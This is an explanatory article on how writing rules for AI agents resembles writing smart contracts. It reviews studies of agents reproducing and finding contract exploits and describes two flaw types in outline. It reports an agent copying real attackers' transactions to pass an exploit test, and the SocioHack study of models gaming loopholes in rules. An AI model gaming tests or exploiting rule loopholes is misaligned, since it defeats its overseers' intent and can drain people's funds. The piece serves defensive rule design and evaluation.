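Any court that tries Medjedovic will have to consider what he planned and whether publishing a contract authorizes every call it accepts. Both questions get harder when an AI agent makes the calls. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running code or making payments. People who write rules for an agent have much the same problem as people who write contracts, because the agent can follow the rules as written and still defeat their purpose.

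### Buterin's comparison with AI safety

In June 2016, Buterin argued that nobody can write down intent in full, borrowing an idea that AI safety researchers call "complexity of value". People want so many different things that any list of their aims leaves some case uncovered. An ordinary person might never come across that case, but a very capable system that maximizes a goal would search everywhere. In his example, an AI told to cure cancer gets 99.99% of the way with molecular biology and reaches 100% by causing human extinction. If it is also told not to kill anyone, it freezes everyone instead, reasoning that this isn't killing because it could wake them up if it wanted to.

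Two weeks later he published an essay addressed to both fields. He wrote that each is trying to regulate a smart, complex and unpredictable system with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible". The difference, he wrote, is that contract designers use agents with an IQ of 5 to control agents with an IQ of 150, while in AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 try to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol*, a later post on Flashbots' research forum, opens with the same comparison.

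He also thought the two fields could share remedies. A fund could have overseers with enough power to rescue it but too little to loot it. Programmers could prove narrow properties, for instance that nobody can take a certain action in less than seven days. Several teams could build the same component separately, so that one team's mistake would not get past all of them.

One reader objected that nothing forces the rules for an AI to be inflexible. Another replied that the "simple and dumb system" was humanity, compared with a superintelligence. But "inflexible" describes humanity even less well, because people change their minds. Contracts have also become more flexible since 2016, because developers can replace the code behind a proxy. In both fields, being able to change a rule helps only if someone can do it before the damage is done. Retraining a model next month won't bring back money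 the agent sent today.

The word "dumb" describes contracts better than it describes the rules people give to AI agents. A contract can only compare numbers and addresses, so it can't apply a rule like "don't buy anything I'd be embarrassed by". A language model can make a reasonable guess at what that rule covers, but nobody can be sure in advance how the model will interpret it.

The two fields also differ in where the opponent comes from. A contract's author can't choose who calls it, and some callers will want to empty it. A model's developers partly shape its aims through training. If they do this well, the agent won't look for gaps in its rules, so the rules don't have to cover everything. If the training rewards the wrong thing, the developers have created an adversary and given it access. An agent that handles money still has to deal with strangers, because anyone who can send it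 a message can try to talk it into a payment.

Smart contracts most closely resemble the fixed limits around an agent, such as a spending cap or a list of permissions, because those limits are ordinary code.

### What fills the gaps in an instruction

In a related comparison, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, likened the reward that a developer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, extra clauses cost money to write, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. The AI system's reward is incomplete for the same reasons.

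One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, since breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because workers know that employers dislike breakages, that colleagues would disapprove, and that a court might make them pay. People can use short contracts because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms.

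Users of smart contracts get much less of that help. The payment goes through before anyone can appeal to a norm, and Judge Clarke's ruling on the Peraire-Bueno brothers shows that a court may later decline to treat expectations as promises.

An agent might learn the missing terms from its training text, which is full of human norms. Today's language models can explain why one shouldn't break a vase. That makes the problem look easier than it did in 2018, but an agent that knows a norm may still break it when rewarded for doing so.

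A court can fill the gap only by holding people responsible for what the agent did. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew, but no programmer wrote a trained model's individual decisions, so a court might have to ask what the person who deployed it knew. A supervisor can fill the gap earlier if the agent stops to ask. Asking a supervisor is the most reliable of the three, but it takes up time the agent was supposed to save.

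### Reproducing known exploits

AI agents can also find gaps in other people's rules, and smart contracts make this easy to measure. Researchers copy a blockchain as it stood just before a past attack, let an agent work on the copy and count the tokens the agent ends up with. All the gains in these studies are simulated.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that gives a language model six tools. It can fetch a contract's code, read its records and test an attack, among other things, and it sees the result of each test before trying again. They ran six models twice on each of 36 past exploits, with up to five tests per run. One target was a token whose ownership anyone could transfer to themselves:

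1. The agent tried to give itself the right to create tokens, and the contract refused.
2. It used the open transfer function to take ownership and gain that right, but then found no market where it could sell the tokens.
3. It created tokens again and redeemed them for the ether that backed them, which brought in 2.36 ether.

A1 reproduced 26 of the 36 exploits, but 21 of those took place before June 2024, the earliest training cutoff listed for any of the models, so the training data could have included accounts of them. A1 succeeded on 63% of a standard set of 27 incidents, compared with 37% for ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that tries large numbers of inputs.

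In a larger study from December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues from research programmes at MATS and Anthropic tested ten models on 405 contracts that people had exploited in real attacks. Each agent had an hour, the contract's source code and a million units of play money, and the researchers counted a success if any of eight attempts worked. They separately examined attacks that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced 13 of the 20 that took place after 1 June 2025. The dollar totals are a weaker measure of skill, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the value in these later cases.

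*Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI and Paradigm built from 117 serious flaws, mostly from public audit contests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws, and some stopped searching after they found one. OpenAI suggests that exploitation suits agents because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until they have drained the funds.

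OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models had probably seen the audit reports in training. Its researchers also checked some of the newer entries and judged that at least four of the "high severity" flaws didn't exist. One supposedly lets an attacker collect two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the contract erases the order's owner at the first cancellation and rejects the second. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has a reason to doubt its competition, but anyone can check its claim about the refunds against the code.

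Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided the memory problem by using 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested was released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, yet none of 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. This result is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.5's 13 out of 20. The difference may be partly because Peng and colleagues made the agents collect the contract's records and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, while Xiao and colleagues supplied the information and money.

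The newest of these tests, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has results between those of the others. It collected 541 past incidents and used 200 of them to test exploitation. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, earned on average 43.7% of what the real attacker had made, at $2.39 per case. But the agents were given the faulty function and the type of flaw, and many of the incidents were old enough to have been in the models' training data.

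| Test | What the agents faced | Result | Simulated gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 past exploits | 26 reproduced | $9.33 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | 405 past exploits | 207 reproduced | $550.1 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | Exploits after the training data ended | 19 reproduced (55.8%) | $4.6 million |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 exploits from 2026 | 0 in 110 attempts | None |
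| Huang and colleagues | 200 past exploits, with the faulty function named | 43.7% of the real profit on average | $57.4 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | 2 new flaws | $3,694 |

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the failures among them are poor evidence of what agents can't do now.

### Finding new flaws

Only the last row of the table resembles a real attacker's work, because nobody had told the agents that there was anything to find. Xiao and colleagues chose recent token contracts with public code and at least $1,000 available for trading, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract. Each model found two previously unknown flaws.

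The first flaw was in a function that helped users estimate their rewards. Its developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so each estimate also added tokens to the caller's balance. The agent called the function repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. A volunteer later rescued the real money and returned it to its owners.

The second flaw was open ownership. The contract collected trading fees for whoever had launched a token, and the launcher was supposed to name a beneficiary. If the launcher didn't name one, anyone could ask for the fees and name their own address. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker as independent and don't report whether AI was involved.

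Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw found. The average flaw was worth $1,847, which left a profit of $109 per flaw before paying anyone to set up the search. The profit was small mostly because the contracts held little money. Earlier in the year, the faulty calculator alone could have yielded nearly $19,000.

A similar calculation explains an imbalance that worried Gervais and Zhou. Suppose one contract in a thousand has a flaw that A1 could plausibly find. With its most expensive model, a run costs $3.59 and succeeds on 54% of such contracts, so the expected cost of one success is

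3.59 / (0.001 × 0.54) ≈ $6,600.

That is close to their estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000. They estimate that a defender breaks even at $60,000. A tenfold gap would be expected if the defender reports the flaw for a reward of a tenth of the money at risk, while the attacker keeps all of it. Larger rewards would narrow the gap. It would also narrow if developers scanned their own contracts before publishing, since they have the whole sum to lose.

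In May 2026, Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, advised people to take their money out of every contract-based financial service, arguing that attackers with AI need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. According to CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says*, critics replied that fewer than 10% of the past year's problems came from code. Both claims can be true, since Aráoz was talking about the future, but the reply suggests that stolen keys and careless management were still easier to exploit than code.

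Defenders can use the same models. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a system called PropertyGPT found 12 previously unknown flaws in smart contracts by generating formal properties for the code to satisfy. People had mostly had to find the right properties themselves, so even modest success at automating this step is useful. But a model can still generate a property that doesn't match the contract's purpose and then prove that the code satisfies it.

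### Following the letter of a rule

An AI agent being tested on its ability to write exploits found a loophole in the test. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the investment firm a16z crypto asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to write attacks for 20 past cases of price manipulation. They gave it access to Etherscan so that it could look up source code. It succeeded in 10 cases, but the researchers then discovered that it had used Etherscan to look up the real attackers' transactions and copy them.

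Nobody had told the agent not to do this. The researchers wanted to know whether it could work out an attack by itself, but they asked it for a profitable attack. After they closed the gap, the agent succeeded in 2 of 20 cases, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. Written guidance raised the success rate to 70%, although the researchers had prepared the guidance from the same 20 cases.

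Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether models would also keep to the letter of laws and regulations while defeating their purpose. They built 72 simulated settings, called SocioHack. Of these, 32 came from real rules whose loopholes regulators or companies had later closed, with the corrections removed. Another 20 contained invented loopholes in realistic institutions, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into fictional worlds. Training then went through repeated rounds:

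1. The model reads the rules, how the setting awards points, and a list of loopholes already closed. It writes several plans for scoring well, and nobody asks it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model translates each plan into actions from a hidden list and works out the score.
3. A plan that uses a closed loophole earns nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
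4. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that earned the most. Any loophole that worked joins the list of closed ones.

In the 32 settings based on real rules, the model's plans matched 61% of the corrections that people had actually made. In a setting about airline tickets, its plan was to book a cheap connecting flight and get off at the stopover, with carry-on luggage only and no frequent-flyer number that could expose the passenger. That plan matched nine of the ten restrictions on the researchers' list.

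The result is less dramatic than the paper's title. The same model without the extra training matched 54% when asked for many plans at once. In the other 40 settings, the training helped with one group (52% against 44%) and hurt with the other (52% against 61%). A model trained on the real rules did better when the researchers moved it to the invented ones, at least at its best point in training. Much of the ability was therefore there before the extra training, and some of it may be memory, since the researchers found the real loopholes in news reports and other public documents.

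Whose intent the model defeated is also debatable. A passenger who leaves at the stopover gets around the airline's pricing, but many passengers would say they had paid for the seat and could leave it empty. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, and the simulation leaves out most of what happens when people enforce real rules.

The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour are more useful to a rule writer. Raising the scoring penalties up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many loopholes the model found. One likely reason is that a larger penalty doesn't affect a plan that never triggers it. When training continued for 100 rounds instead of 10, some later plans kept the old loophole and adapted only to the wording of the correction. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged 37% of the loopholes. Models often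 refused when asked directly to find loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to score well.

### Lessons for people who write the rules

The first lesson is to limit totals as well as single actions. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 at a time without asking. It can pay for a $400 purchase in eight parts, just as a liquidator can get around a limit on each repayment. Adding a weekly limit of $200 caps its losses for the week however it divides the payments. This limit has to apply to a budget shared by all copies of the agent, because ten copies with separate limits could spend $2,000 a week. It should also count commitments, since an agent that signs a $5,000 contract due next year has spent nothing this week.

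Agents seem inclined to repeat what works. In one of the simulated exploits, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it attacked every pool that held the flawed token. A cap on each pool would have done little to stop it. But none of these studies gave an agent a spending limit to see whether it would split its payments. OpenAI expects agents to make more payments in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, and included flaws from a blockchain built for payments in its test. That part of the test measures attacks on payment contracts, not how an agent treats its own budget.

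Access should be denied unless someone has granted it. Both new flaws that Xiao and colleagues reported came from contracts that allowed access by default. One contract let callers change its records because a keyword was missing, and the other let anyone collect the fees because a field was blank. If a permission for an agent is left blank, the agent should have no access. Each permission should also cover only what the agent needs, so an agent that needs source code gets the source code but not a record of every later transaction.

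A rule can easily be too restrictive, though. Huang and colleagues asked agents to repair flawed contracts, then replayed the original attack and some legitimate transactions. Repairs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also left all the legitimate transactions working. People who have to approve every small request from an overly restricted agent may eventually grant it everything.

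Rules for agents are harder to review in combination than rules for contracts. An assistant allowed to read private email and post on a public website can publish the email, although either permission alone is harmless. As with a contract's functions, a rule about outcomes covers every combination at once. But a contract can check "no account may end up insolvent" with arithmetic, while enforcing "no private information may leave the company" requires somebody to recognize the information after the agent has rephrased it. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes because a plan may become harmful only when the model combines several permitted steps.

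A delay before irreversible steps gives people time to notice a mistake, if someone reviews the steps. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 33 hours. If only ten are irreversible, such as sending money or deleting the last copy of a file, reviewing those would take 20 minutes. Someone still has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and an agent could reach an irreversible result through steps that look harmless.

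Payments can be delayed for a day, but people trying to stop the damage need to be able to pause them immediately. Gervais and Zhou used the timing of past attacks to estimate the chance that a defender with A1 would act before the attacker. It was 86% to 89% if the defender detected the flaw immediately, and 6% to 21% after a week's delay.

Finally, a rule can state its purpose. "Spend at most $50 at a time, so that I see anything expensive before you buy it" shows that splitting a $400 purchase into eight payments is wrong, and a reviewer who finds the payments doesn't have to guess the intent. It is uncertain whether stating the purpose would change an agent's behaviour. A good test would give models the same rules with and without a stated purpose, under the same pressure to score well. The model in SocioHack missed most of its own loopholes, so someone other than the agent should do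 the reviewing, and a second model of the same kind may miss the same things.

Stating a purpose also creates the risk that an agent might reason that its owner would obviously approve of a $400 purchase, so the limit doesn't apply. To prevent this, the purpose should only add restrictions. The agent may buy something if the limit and the purpose both allow it. If only one allows it, the agent has to ask the owner. The wallet that Buterin proposed is similar, in that it would act only when a user's overlapping instructions agree.
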